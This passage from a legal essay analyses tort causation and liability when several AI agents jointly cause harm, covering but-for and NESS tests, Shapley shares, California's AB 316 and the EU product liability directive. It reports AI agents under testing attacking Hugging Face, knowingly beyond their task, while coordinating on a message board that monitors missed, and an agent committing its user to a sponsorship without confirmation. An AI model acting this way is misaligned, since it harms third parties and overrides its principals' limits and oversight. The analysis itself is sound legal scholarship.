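That comes close to conceding but-for causation, though a defence lawyer could still point to two gaps. First, OpenAI improved its monitors during the investigation with the benefit of hindsight, so a merely careful company's monitors might have missed more. Second, an alert prevents harm only if somebody acts on it. An OpenAI team had noticed message-board activity in late May, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert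 on 27 June. In early July the security team responded to an outage the agents had caused, but its leaders did not know about the message board, and the tests resumed.

OpenAI could therefore argue that its staff would have mishandled another alert. If one company were responsible for the missing alert and another for the mishandling, this would be a double omission, as with the hospital pharmacist. But both failures are OpenAI's, and a careful company would have corrected both.

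A claim about OpenAI's other safeguards would be harder to prove. The company found that its production setup can make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during this kind of test. If the number of attackers had fallen in proportion, about seven would have remained, and nobody knows whether that would have been enough to cause the harm. OpenAI also had a reason to relax those safeguards, since it wanted to measure what the models could do, whereas monitoring would not have interfered with that measurement.

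### California's suit

On 16 November 2026, California's Attorney General sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC under unfair competition and public nuisance law. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state rejects the description of the AI as "rogue" and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The state therefore attributes the wrongdoing to OpenAI's own decisions and treats the hundreds of agents as something the company failed to contain.

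*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the state wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) adds that the state seeks to restore money that people and organisations lost and to collect penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of the 700 agents as a violation, each defendant would owe $1.75 million in penalties for the attack. The state's theory suggests counting violations by what OpenAI did and what it told the public instead.

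OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. Like the point about other cars in the Tesla case, this concerns how much care was reasonable, and does not show that more care would have failed to prevent the harm. OpenAI has also said that "no human directed" the agents' actions. *Acting with AI* notes that a California statute, AB 316, stops companies that develop or use an AI system from relying on its autonomy as a standalone defence, so this argument is unlikely to help OpenAI there.

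### The same agents with different owners

If 70 firms had instead each run ten of the 700 agents, each firm could say that the other 690 agents would have broken in without its ten. The harm would again be overdetermined, even though the agents had done the same things.

A firm passes the but-for test if its agents cast more votes than there were to spare. In the reservoir case, there were two votes to spare. A firm that had supplied two of the agents would therefore not be a but-for cause, but a firm that had supplied three would be, because if it had taken care, only two votes to open would have remained.

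A firm with three agents could exploit this by putting each one in a separate subsidiary. The limited-liability "A-corps" that *How to Count AIs* proposes could have the same effect if each agent had its own. The proposal allows for tougher rules if owners use A-corps to avoid liability, such as making it easier for victims to hold the owners liable or abolishing limited liability for A-corps. But those rules help only after a court has found some company liable, and under the but-for test none of the three subsidiaries would be. A court would have to treat the three as one defendant or use the NESS test, under which each vote counts as a cause, whoever owns the agent.

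### Vicarious liability

An employer is vicariously liable for torts that its employees commit on the job, even if the employer was careful. The victim must show that the wrongdoer was an employee and committed a tort within the scope of the job. Under a 1958 American rule cited in *How to Count AIs*, conduct falls outside that scope if it differs in kind from what the employer authorised, goes far beyond the authorised time or place, or does too little to serve the employer's purposes.

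AI agents don't fit the first two requirements. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) points out that an AI system is not a person, so it cannot legally be an employee or an agent. Huberman (2021), in *A Theory of Vicarious Liability for Autonomous-Machine-Caused Harm*, notes that a machine owes no duties in tort. When a machine causes harm through behaviour it learned for itself, and no human was careless, the victim is in much the same position as the victim of a natural event.

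*Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, which the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce commissioned from Lavy, Munden and colleagues, sets out the law on harms that nobody intended. According to the law firm Freshfields, the main conclusion of the final version, dated 7 July 2026, is that English law can generally deal with such harms by allocating responsibility among people and companies, without a new regime for AI.

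Huberman would change the law so that whoever deploys an autonomous machine is liable for the tortious harm it causes in the course of deployment. Lior, in *Addressing AI-Related Harms Through Existing Tort Doctrines*, thinks courts could already apply the rule of employer liability to AI. The responsible party would be whoever had the most power to affect the system's actions by monitoring, supervising and guiding it. Lior expects this to be the developer at first, but more often the operator or owner as agents become common.

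This choice determines whether the reservoir case is overdetermined. If the deployer is responsible for the agents, the reservoir's operator is responsible for all five votes and cannot blame any of them on someone else. It would owe the town $10 million even though it took every reasonable precaution, and would have to recover the money from the five firms. If the developers are responsible for the agents, each of the five firms is responsible for one vote and can again argue that the other four were enough.

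Even if the law treated AI agents like employees, the but-for test could still block a victim's claim. An employer is vicariously liable only if an employee committed a tort. Suppose five employees of one company each carelessly vote to open the valve. Under the but-for test, none of them caused the flood, so none committed a tort and the company is not vicariously liable. The town would do better to sue the company for training all five badly. Likewise, a victim of the Hugging Face attack would do better to sue OpenAI for its own carelessness than to argue that its agents are like employees.

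Scope would also be a problem, because Wijk and colleagues found that the agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. If an employee broke into another company's computers to do better in an internal exam, the employer would have a decent argument that the break-in was not part of the job. Lior would remove that argument for AI, on the view that a principal is liable for everything its AI agent does. *Acting with AI* would keep the distinction between acts within and outside the assignment, and would also apply product liability when an agent departs from its assignment on its own.

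### Concerted action

People who act together can each be liable for all the harm, even if one of them did nothing that was needed. When two drivers race on a public road and one hits a pedestrian, the other may be liable without having touched anyone. *Acting with AI* describes three routes to this result under the American Law Institute's second Restatement. The defendant may have:

- acted under a common plan with the wrongdoer;
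- given substantial help or encouragement to someone else's breach of duty (the Restatement requires the defendant to have known that it was a breach);
- substantially assisted a harmful result while breaching a duty of its own.

If the Hugging Face attackers had been people, the first route would easily have applied. They divided up the work, one of them handed out hundreds of assignments, and they developed signals for telling one another to wait or stop. But the law requires a plan among people or companies. If agents belonging to several firms had met on the same message board, the firms themselves would not have agreed to anything. And because an AI system is not an agent in the legal sense, its plans don't automatically count as its firm's plans.

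Under the second route, liability depends on what each firm's staff knew. A firm would have little defence if its staff found the board, saw the firm's agents helping a rival's agents attack someone else, and left them running. A firm that never looked would not be liable under this route. This unfortunately rewards firms for not looking, though the failure to look might itself be negligent.

The third route fits the reservoir case best because it requires no agreement and each firm was itself careless. But a firm will argue that it did not "substantially" assist by casting a fifth vote when three were enough, and the court must again decide whether an unneeded vote contributed to the flood. Concerted action is unnecessary here if the judge accepts the reasoning of the leaning-car example, and will probably fail if the judge rejects it.

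### Who bears the risk that a firm cannot pay?

Suppose a court has found all five firms liable and equally at fault. The flood is a single loss that nobody can trace to particular votes, like the losses from the lockdown in the Covid-19 insurance case. Each firm's share is $2 million. If all five can pay, the court's choice of rule makes little difference.

Under joint and several liability, the town can collect the full $10 million from any one firm, which must then recover the others' shares from them. Under several liability, each firm owes the town only its own share. The difference appears when some of the firms are insolvent:

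| | Joint and several liability | Several liability, equal shares |
|---|---|---|
| All five solvent: each pays | $2 million | $2 million |
| Two insolvent: each of the other three pays | about $3.33 million | $2 million |
| Two insolvent: the town receives | $10 million | $6 million |
| Four insolvent: the last firm pays | $10 million | $2 million |

American states differ, and many mix the two rules. Florida generally uses several liability, so Tesla owed only 33% of the compensatory damages for the Key Largo crash. In California, each defendant is liable for all of the victim's economic losses, but only for its own share of losses such as pain and suffering. Some other states impose joint liability only on a defendant whose share of the fault reaches a set level, often around half, which none of five equally careless firms would reach.

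Joint and several liability makes the last solvent firm pay the full $10 million, even though it cast only one of five votes and its vote was not needed. This seems harsh, but the firm was careless, and if it didn't cover the insolvent firms' shares, the town would bear that loss despite having done nothing wrong. The court already rejected the argument that the unneeded vote excuses the firm when it found the firm liable.

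The better objection is that, in practice, a firm that supplied one agent to a system of hundreds could owe the whole loss, and might reasonably refuse to supply agents to shared systems. Insurance would reduce this problem. Lior notes that more insurers are offering policies for AI, and the reservoir's operator could require every supplier to carry $10 million of cover. The operator is also better placed than the town to check that suppliers have it.

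### Dividing the bill with the Shapley value

Equal shares are an obvious choice for five equal votes, but the right division is less obvious when some agents have more influence than others. One method is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing what a group achieves among its members. To calculate it, we list every order in which the agents' votes to open could arrive one at a time. In each order, one vote brings the total up to the number required. An agent's share is the fraction of orders in which its vote does this.

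At the reservoir, the third vote to arrive opens the valve. The five agents' votes can arrive in 120 orders, and each agent's vote is third in 24 of them, so each firm's Shapley share is 24/120, or 1/5, and each pays $2 million. Shapley shares always add up to one, unlike the degrees of responsibility, which added up to 5/3 across the five firms.

Now suppose that there are four agents, one with two votes and three with one vote each, and that three votes are still needed. All four vote to open. The two-vote agent is equally likely to arrive in each of four positions:

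1. If it comes first, there are only two votes, so it doesn't open the valve.
2. If it comes second, it raises the total from one to three and opens the valve.
3. If it comes third, it raises the total from two to four and opens the valve.
4. If it comes last, the other three have already opened the valve.

The agent with two votes opens the valve in half of the orders, so its share is 1/2, and the other three agents have 1/6 each. Of a $10 million loss, the first firm pays $5 million and the others about $1.67 million each. If the loss were divided by votes, they would pay $4 million and $2 million each. The first firm pays more under the Shapley value because its agent needs only one ally, while an agent with one vote needs either the two-vote agent or both of the other one-vote agents. In the earlier system where agents held 49, 49 and 2 votes out of 100, each agent's firm would pay a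 third.

Under this method, a firm could pay less by splitting its agent. Suppose the first firm splits its agent into two agents with one vote each and puts them in separate companies. Each of the five agents now has a share of 1/5, so the two companies together pay $4 million instead of $5 million, although their combined votes haven't changed. A court therefore has to decide who counts as a single contributor before it calculates the shares.

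The Shapley value also leaves out fault. If the first of the five reservoir firms had ignored an explicit warning about the gauge while the others had overlooked a subtle defect, the first firm's share would still be 1/5. A jury might reasonably find it twice as blameworthy as each of the others and charge it $3.33 million, leaving the others to pay about $1.67 million each. The calculation also doesn't account for who can pay, or for parties that cast no vote, such as an operator that designed the voting system badly.

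Calculating Shapley shares also requires knowing what every possible group would have done. That is easy for the valve but not for the Hugging Face attack, where an investigator would have to work out which groups of agents could have broken in without the rest. Ten agents can form 1,024 groups, counting the empty one, and each might need many replays. Shapley shares are therefore most useful for systems with an explicit decision rule, as a starting point that the court adjusts for fault.

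### When some of the contributors were careful

Suppose the first two reservoir firms skipped their checks, while the other three did theirs but missed the fault. All five agents voted to open the valve. Each agent's Shapley value is still 1/5, but the three careful firms owe nothing because they breached no duty. Either the two careless firms cover the careful firms' $6 million share, or the town bears that loss itself.

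The American Law Institute has considered a simpler version of this problem. The merging-fires rule in section 27 of its third Restatement settles whether a defendant caused the harm but not how much the defendant owes. Section 12 of the volume on remedies takes up the second question. Sebok (2024), in *Damages*, sets out its approach, as drafted, to four situations:

| | The other cause was also wrongful | The other cause was innocent |
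|---|---|---|
| Both operated at the same time | Both wrongdoers are liable, and the court may divide the damages between them | No position |
| The other cause came later | The first wrongdoer pays for the whole loss, including what follows the second event | The first wrongdoer pays only for losses up to the second event |

The lower row matches the results in *Baker* and *Jobling*, the English cases about the man shot in his injured leg and the man who developed a spinal disease. The drafters left the top right-hand box open because two of their principles conflict there: wrongdoers must repair all the natural consequences of what they did, but nobody has to compensate a victim for harm that natural causes would have produced anyway. Sebok observes that the drafters judged the principles to be evenly balanced, not the case law.

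The two careless firms together owe $10 million under the first principle and nothing under the second, since the three careful firms' votes would have opened the valve anyway. A court could compromise by charging the two firms their Shapley shares, $4 million in all. Neither principle supports that figure, but the compromise would soften a sharp jump in liability under the second principle. If one of the three apparently careful firms turned out to have been careless, only two innocent votes would remain, too few to open the valve, and the careless firms would owe the full $10 million instead of nothing. The parties would therefore probably spend most of the trial on whether a third firm was careless.

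Sebok also objects to the lower left-hand box. In his example, a wrongdoer injures a basketball player who has a five-year contract at $1 million a year, ending his career. A year later, a doctor's malpractice would have ended it anyway. The first wrongdoer owes $5 million, but would have owed only $1 million if the second event had been natural. Sebok cannot see why the first wrongdoer should owe more because the second event was somebody's fault. Wright's explanation of *Baker* answers this fairly well, since the player would have earned all $5 million without any wrongdoing.

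Sebok's objection to the lower right-hand box is harder to dismiss. He imagines a woman who becomes infertile through someone's negligence and a year later catches a disease that would have made her infertile anyway. Under the draft, she recovers damages for one year's loss. Sebok thinks she should recover for a lifetime of disappointment, but admits that he has no airtight argument for this. He finds a tension in the draft, under which courts should also not cut off damages for actual losses because of hypothetical events. The infertility the disease would have caused was hypothetical, because she was already infertile.

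### When nobody knows whose agent did it

Two well-known American rules divide liability among several defendants, but they address missing evidence rather than overdetermined harm. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired toward a companion, and pellets from a single shot hit him in the face, but nobody could tell which hunter had fired it. As Geistfeld recounts in *The Doctrinal Unity of Alternative Liability and Market-Share Liability*, the California Supreme Court shifted the burden of proof to the hunters and held both jointly liable if neither could clear himself. One of the hunters had not hit the victim, whereas each of the five reservoir firms is known to have supplied a vote.

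In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the same court extended this reasoning to makers of the drug DES. Many companies had sold it, and a victim usually could not show whose product had injured her. The court let her sue manufacturers that together had a substantial share of the market, and later made clear that each owed only its own share. A company with 10% of the market pays 10% of the damages, even though it probably did not cause this victim's injury. Geistfeld reports that courts split roughly evenly over whether to accept this approach. He defends it by arguing that the victim has proved causation against the manufacturers as a group, so each should pay in proportion to its part in the group.

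Lior suggests using market-share liability for AI because a few large companies dominate the industry and their models are similar. This could help if, for instance, an agent destroyed a company's records and no log showed which of two models it had been running. But DES was the same drug whoever made it, while AI models differ in how often they make a particular mistake. Geistfeld's account can handle this difference because it holds that liability should follow the risk each defendant created, and that market share is only one measure of that risk. Suppose the loss is $1.1 million and customers use the two models equally often, but the first model destroys records ten times as often as the second. If liability were divided by market share, each developer would pay $550,000. If it were divided by risk, the first model's developer would pay $1 million and the second's would pay $100,000.

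Neither measure makes sense for the reservoir. A firm that sells 60% of all AI agents but cast one of the five votes did no more to open the valve than the others. Its market share would only help estimate how likely it was to be responsible if the records were missing. But the two problems can occur together. Wijk and colleagues note that their data on the Hugging Face attack omitted a small fraction of the agents' activity. If 70 firms had run those agents, a court might first have to decide which firms took part, perhaps by shifting the burden of proof as in *Summers*, and then divide the loss among them even though no single firm was necessary for the harm.

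## Which defences should the law allow for harm done by AI agents?

Legislators have begun to abolish the defence that an AI system acted on its own, as California has done, but they have mostly kept the defence that the harm would have happened anyway. New product liability rules in the European Union (EU) make that defence harder to prove. Whether the law should restrict it further depends on which form of it a defendant uses. If two careless companies can each escape liability by arguing that the other would have caused the harm anyway, neither has much reason to be careful. But a company can fairly object to paying if the safeguard it omitted would not have prevented the harm.

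### California's ban on blaming the machine

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff from arguing that the system "autonomously caused the harm". The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis of an earlier draft, found no case in which a defendant had won with this argument. It gave the example of a tribunal that made Air Canada pay despite the airline's argument that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

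Two business groups opposed that draft because they feared that judges would read it as excluding any evidence about an AI system, even evidence relevant to causation, foreseeability or someone else's fault. The final version expressly lets defendants present all three kinds of evidence. The Children's Advocacy Institute's *Request for Signature* (2025), a letter from one of the bill's sponsors, says that the Senate's amendments removed the opposition. The institute compares the rule to a dog-bite lawsuit, in which a negligent owner can't shift the blame to the dog.

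The "would have happened anyway" defence therefore survives, because it is an argument about causation. A defendant who blames the agent's autonomy accepts that the agent caused the harm but denies that a human should answer for it. A reservoir firm that points to the other four votes is arguing that its own agent made no difference. The firm can still show a California jury the voting record, even though it cannot argue that its agent decided for itself.

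Some arguments will be harder to classify, such as a firm's claim that its agent would have voted to open the valve however carefully the firm had built it. A judge should probably allow this argument, even though it sounds like blaming the machine, because the firm is also claiming that more care would have changed nothing. But a firm should not be able to assign part of the blame to the agent itself, because the statute preserves evidence about the fault of another "person or entity" and an AI agent is neither.

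A developer could also revive the barred excuse by arguing that nobody could have foreseen what the agent would do. Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, proposes limiting this argument when an autonomous agent injures someone. Agents are hard to predict partly because developers choose designs that perform well over designs that people can understand, and Abungu thinks developers should not benefit from that choice. Courts deciding whether a developer owed a duty of care would treat injury through malfunction, misalignment or misuse as foreseeable. They would still examine the facts closely when deciding breach and scope of liability. The proposal does not change the rules on factual causation, so a reservoir firm could lose on foreseeability and still escape liability because of the surplus votes.

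### The EU's new product liability rules

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for defective products even if they were careful, and it counts software as a product. It covers products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. (The original text said "after 9 December", which left products released that day under neither the old rules nor the new ones until a correction in May 2026.) Older products stay under the 1985 directive, but the preamble treats a substantial software update as a new release, so many existing AI systems will probably come under the new rules before long.

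The directive lets only individuals claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property that they do not use exclusively for work, and the loss of data that they do not use for work. Residents whose homes the reservoir flooded could claim, but the company that owns the mill could not. Nor could Hugging Face claim for the attack on its systems. The directive also excludes free and open-source software that developers supply outside commercial activity.

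Chatbots raise a further problem because the preamble says that information is not a product. Rimkutė (2025), in *The New EU Product Liability Directive*, notes that an earlier ruling by the EU's Court of Justice still applies. The court held that printing harmful advice does not make a newspaper a defective product. A developer could cite the ruling if its chatbot only told a user something dangerous, but the ruling would help much less if the developer's agent deleted the user's files.

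Article 9 requires the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence once the claimant has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and it can protect trade secrets. It can also require the defendant to present the evidence in an easily understandable form, which matters when the evidence is a million lines of agent logs.

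Under Article 10, claimants must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. But courts will presume a defect if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctions in ordinary use. They will presume causation if the product is defective and the damage is of a kind that such a defect typically causes. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant needs to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. According to the preamble, claimants need not explain how an AI system works to show such difficulty.

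The defendant may rebut all of these presumptions, so they help when nobody knows what happened but do little when the harm was overdetermined and the records are good. A court could readily presume that an agent's tendency to misread a water gauge caused a flood, but the firm would rebut this with the record of the other four votes. A court might also presume that a prescription agent's failure to raise an alert caused an overdose, and the developer would respond with evidence that the pharmacist dismissed 95% of alerts unread.

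Article 12 allows companies that are liable for the same damage to be held jointly and severally liable, but it doesn't help a victim establish that each company is liable.

Under Article 13, a manufacturer remains fully liable even if a third party's act or omission also caused the damage. The preamble gives the example of a hacker who exploits a security flaw in a product. A court can still reduce the award if the victim was at fault, for instance by neglecting to install a security update. The overdosed patient would argue that the pharmacist's inattention was an omission of this kind. The developer would reply that Article 13 applies only where the defect was also a cause, and that this defect made no difference. The wording supports the developer, but a court might read the article in the patient's favour because its stated purpose is to protect consumers.

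The directive does not define causation. Rimkutė observes that it regulates causation only by presuming it. National courts will presumably start from their own tests, most of which require but-for causation but make exceptions for causes that were each sufficient. Those exceptions don't cover the reservoir votes, which were not each sufficient.

The residents may be able to avoid this problem by suing the reservoir's operator as a manufacturer. The directive's definition of a manufacturer includes someone who develops a product for their own use, and a manufacturer is liable for defective components it builds into its product. If the operator combined five agents into one voting system and used it commercially, it is arguably the manufacturer of the whole system. A system that opens the valve because of a faulty gauge is defective, and without that defect there would have been no flood.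 The residents could then recover damages without anyone deciding whether a single vote was a cause. That issue would come up later, when the operator tried to recover the money from the five firms.

Carelessness is also irrelevant under the directive, so it doesn't help a company to show that a check it skipped would have missed the fault. Under Article 11, the company has to prove that the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, which is much harder. Member states may remove even that defence in some circumstances.

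The AI Liability Directive, a companion law that the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have covered claims based on carelessness. According to Rimkutė, the Commission withdrew it in February 2025. Under certain conditions, courts would have presumed that a defendant's fault caused what the AI system did or failed to do. The victim would still have had to prove that the system's conduct caused the damage, so the proposal would not have settled the reservoir case either. Each country's own law still governs claims by businesses and claims based on fault.

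### What two firms would do

An example shows how the defence affects incentives. Two firms work on the same project, and carelessness by either is enough to cause a $10 million loss. Being careful costs each firm $1 million. The table shows what the first firm spends on care or damages.

| The first firm's choice | If the second firm is careful | If the second firm is careless |
|---|---|---|
| Careful, under either rule | $1 million | $1 million |
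| Careless, under a pure but-for rule | $10 million | Nothing |
| Careless, if careless firms share the loss equally | $10 million | $5 million |

Under the pure but-for rule, if both firms are careless, neither pays, because the loss would have happened even if one of them had been careful. Neither firm has a reason to start taking care, since it would spend $1 million and save nothing. The victim bears a $10 million loss that $2 million of care would have prevented. If careless firms share the loss instead, each firm saves money by taking care, whatever the other does.

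The but-for rule doesn't make this bad result inevitable. If both firms are careful, neither gains by becoming careless, because a firm that was careless alone would pay the full $10 million. Carelessness benefits a firm only if it is more than 90% sure that the other will be careless too. Firms are rarely that sure about strangers, but they could be if they have licensed the same untested model or know that nobody in their industry runs a particular check.

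The same table applies to a double omission. If a patient is safe only when the developer's agent raises an alert and the hospital's pharmacist reads it, carelessness by either is enough to cause the harm. Under the but-for rule, the developer and the hospital can both save money by neglecting their parts if each expects the other to do the same.

The but-for rule works even less well at the reservoir. Suppose each of the five agents is certain to misread the gauge unless its firm does a check costing $1 million. If nobody checks, no firm is liable, so the first firm to check gains nothing. The second gains nothing either, because no firm is liable when four are careless. Careless firms are liable only when exactly three remain. If careless firms instead share the loss equally, each of the five initially faces a bill of $2 million and has a reason to check. The checks would stop at three,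 which is as many as the town needs.

### Strict liability

Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm its product causes even if it took reasonable care. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, argues on economic grounds that developers should normally be strictly liable, because buyers cannot judge complex agents well enough for competition to drive out risky ones, while developers can improve their agents and explain their limits. Herbosch would make exceptions where a well-informed deployer freely chose to take the risk, and where much of the benefit goes to people outside the transaction.

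Strict product liability would remove a difficult step from many lawsuits because it requires proof only that the defect caused the harm. As Herbosch points out, even a well-built agent sometimes makes harmful mistakes, so a victim struggles to prove that better development would have prevented a particular one. Suing the deployer is no easier, because a human doing the same job might have made the same mistake. Strict liability would also help when some of the reservoir firms were careful. All five would be liable for their defective agents, so a careless firm could not excuse itself by pointing to the votes of careful firms' agents.

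The surplus votes would remain a problem under strict liability. If a legislature adopted it but kept a pure but-for test, all five firms would still escape liability. Wagner (2024) notes in *Causal AI* that causation matters even more under strict liability because, without a requirement of fault, it largely determines who is responsible.

There is also a serious economic objection, which Herbosch accepts. A driverless car that prevents accidents protects many people who never paid for it. A developer who pays for every crash the car causes, but earns nothing from those it prevents, may sell too few cars. Herbosch suggests spreading the cost through compulsory insurance or subsidies. That could work for cars, whose accident rates insurers can measure, but it would be harder for a new kind of agent with no accident record.

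### Making one party answer for the agent

Holding companies vicariously liable for their AI agents would remove the overdetermination only if one company were responsible for enough of the agents that the harm would not have happened without them. The reservoir's operator might be such a company.

The main objection is that the responsible party may have had little control. *Acting with AI* discusses a man who asked an agent to get him a speaking slot or some meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed on his behalf to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000). He had set the goal but not the method, so the paper compares him to someone who hires an independent contractor and is not usually liable for how the contractor does the job. The paper would first consider the liability of whoever let the agent make large commitments without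 asking for confirmation. That seems right for individual users, but the comparison is less persuasive for a company that runs thousands of agents for profit and can decide what each may do.

### Putting the burden on whoever keeps the logs

*Acting with AI* would require developers or deployers to keep tamper-evident records of an agent's instructions, actions and approvals. If records were missing or selective, a court could infer that the missing material would have hurt the party that controlled them, or make that party disprove the claim. Herbosch expects that shifting the burden of proof would encourage companies to keep good logs. Similarly, under the EU directive's preamble, a court should presume that a product is defective if it lacks logging that the law requires.

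This rule is sensible when evidence is missing, but it does not resolve cases of overdetermined harm, because a reservoir firm would gladly hand over complete logs.

The party with the logs may also be the wrong one to bear the burden of proof. In the prescription case, the hospital holds the records of which alerts the pharmacist opened, but the developer claims that another alert would have made no difference. Placing the burden on whoever makes that claim would be simpler. California already does this for AI companies that say they would have dismissed a whistleblower anyway.

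### Paying in proportion to the risk

Some courts compensate patients for a lost chance of recovery when they can't prove that a doctor's mistake made the difference. Herbosch would extend this approach to AI in medicine and sees a case for using it more widely. In the prescription example, where proper alerts would have protected about 50 of 1,000 patients, the developer pays nothing under the ordinary standard of proof. If each patient's loss is $100,000, proportional liability would make the developer pay each patient $5,000. That comes to $5 million, which is about the loss its carelessness caused.

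A court would need to know how much risk the missing safeguard added. Wagner distinguishes this forward-looking causation, the probability that a type of act will cause a type of harm, from the backward-looking causation that courts normally examine. Wagner expects future AI systems that can infer causes from ordinary data to help mainly with the forward-looking kind, so estimates of the added risk may become easier to make.

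Proportional liability fails in the reservoir case, however, because it can charge the firms too little or too much. If the five agents always make the same mistake together, each firm's added risk is zero, and the town again recovers nothing. If the agents err independently, each 10% of the time, one firm's check would have cut the risk of a flood by about 57%. Charging each of the five firms 57% of the loss would raise about $28 million for a $10 million flood. A court could scale those shares down to match the loss, but scaling can't help when the agents err together, because every share is zero.

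### Penalties that need no proof of harm

A civil penalty for skipping a required check, like a criminal offence that requires no harm, does not depend on proving causation. Such penalties also work on firms that damages cannot deter. A company with only $500,000 in assets can't lose more than that in a lawsuit, so it has little financial reason to spend $1 million on precautions, but a regulator could refuse to let it operate until it had done the check.

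The penalty for skipping a check has to be large enough to make up for the chance that the firm won't be caught. If inspectors find one skipped check in ten, the fine must exceed $10 million to make a check that costs $1 million worthwhile for the firm. That looks excessive when the firm's agent has harmed nobody. It may be better to inspect more often, so that a smaller fine is enough.

A regulator must also know in advance which precautions are worth taking. AI agents' abilities change within months, so a required check may be obsolete before the rule takes effect. At the reservoir, requiring all five firms to check would cost $5 million when three checks were enough, although the extra two might protect against a failed check. Fines normally go to the state, so the town would still need a claim for damages.

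### The case for keeping the defence

Abolishing the defence entirely would also cause problems. A defendant who changed nothing has, in one sense, left the victim no worse off, and tort law does not otherwise make people pay for carelessness that does no harm. A company that skipped a test that would not have prevented the harm can reasonably ask for the same treatment.

Another worry is overdeterrence, which means making people spend more on safety than it is worth. Suppose care costs each of the two firms $6 million instead of $1 million, and each careless firm must pay the full $10 million even if the other has already paid it. Both firms will choose care, spending $12 million to prevent a $10 million loss. Ordinary joint and several liability avoids this because the victim can collect the loss only once.

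Liability for omitting useless precautions can also make people less safe. If a developer has to pay whenever its agent fails to raise an alert, even one that no reasonable pharmacist could have acted on, its cheapest option is to have the agent raise alerts about everything, and pharmacists will then ignore even more of them.

Small contributors have the strongest complaint, since one of them could owe the whole loss if the other suppliers went bankrupt. The rule that excuses trivial contributions helps them little, because they can't tell in advance what a judge will call trivial. The EU directive offers some relief to small companies whose software goes into someone else's product. They can agree with the manufacturer that it will not try to recover damages from them. Victims can still sue the small company, but if they collect from the manufacturer, the manufacturer bears the loss. A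 cap on what a minor contributor owes the other defendants would have a similar effect.

These are good reasons to limit what a defendant pays, and to excuse a defendant whose precaution would have been useless. They give much less support to a rule under which five careless firms owe nothing for a flood they caused together.

### Which forms should survive?

A careless firm may argue that other causes acting at the same moment would have done the harm without it. The law should reject this defence when the other causes were also wrongful, because otherwise each additional careless firm would help shield the rest from liability. Courts should treat each contribution as a cause, as the NESS (necessary element of a sufficient set) test does, and then divide the loss. The case for rejecting the defence is weaker when the other causes were innocent. A reasonable compromise would let a careless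 firm seek lower damages if it proves that the innocent causes alone would have produced the harm. The firm should bear the burden of proof because the victim did nothing wrong and is unlikely to know how each supplier tested its agent.

**A later cause** should still limit damages for continuing losses such as earnings, but only if that cause was innocent. Otherwise, two wrongdoers could each avoid liability for the same loss by pointing to the other. The same limit should apply when a developer argues that the user would have found help elsewhere. The argument should be allowed if the alternative was innocent, such as a library, but not if it was a rival's careless chatbot. Even with a library, the developer should have to show that this particular user would have gone there and still done the harm.

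If the victim was already about to suffer the loss, that too should reduce the damages, but courts should demand strong evidence of it. Even with good evidence, the developer of an AI system that dispatches ambulances to dying patients could pay very little for many careless mistakes, because each patient had little time left. Raising the damages above what the patients lost would be a poor remedy. Penalties for unsafe conduct would work better because they don't depend on how long a victim would have lived.

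A defendant who proves that the precaution it failed to take would have been useless should normally defeat a negligence claim, since otherwise people would pay for carelessness that had no effect. The defence should fail if the precaution would have been useless only because somebody else was careless too. Courts should then follow Oklahoma's approach to warning labels and hold both the developer and the hospital liable if a reasonable pharmacist would have acted on the alert and prevented the overdose.
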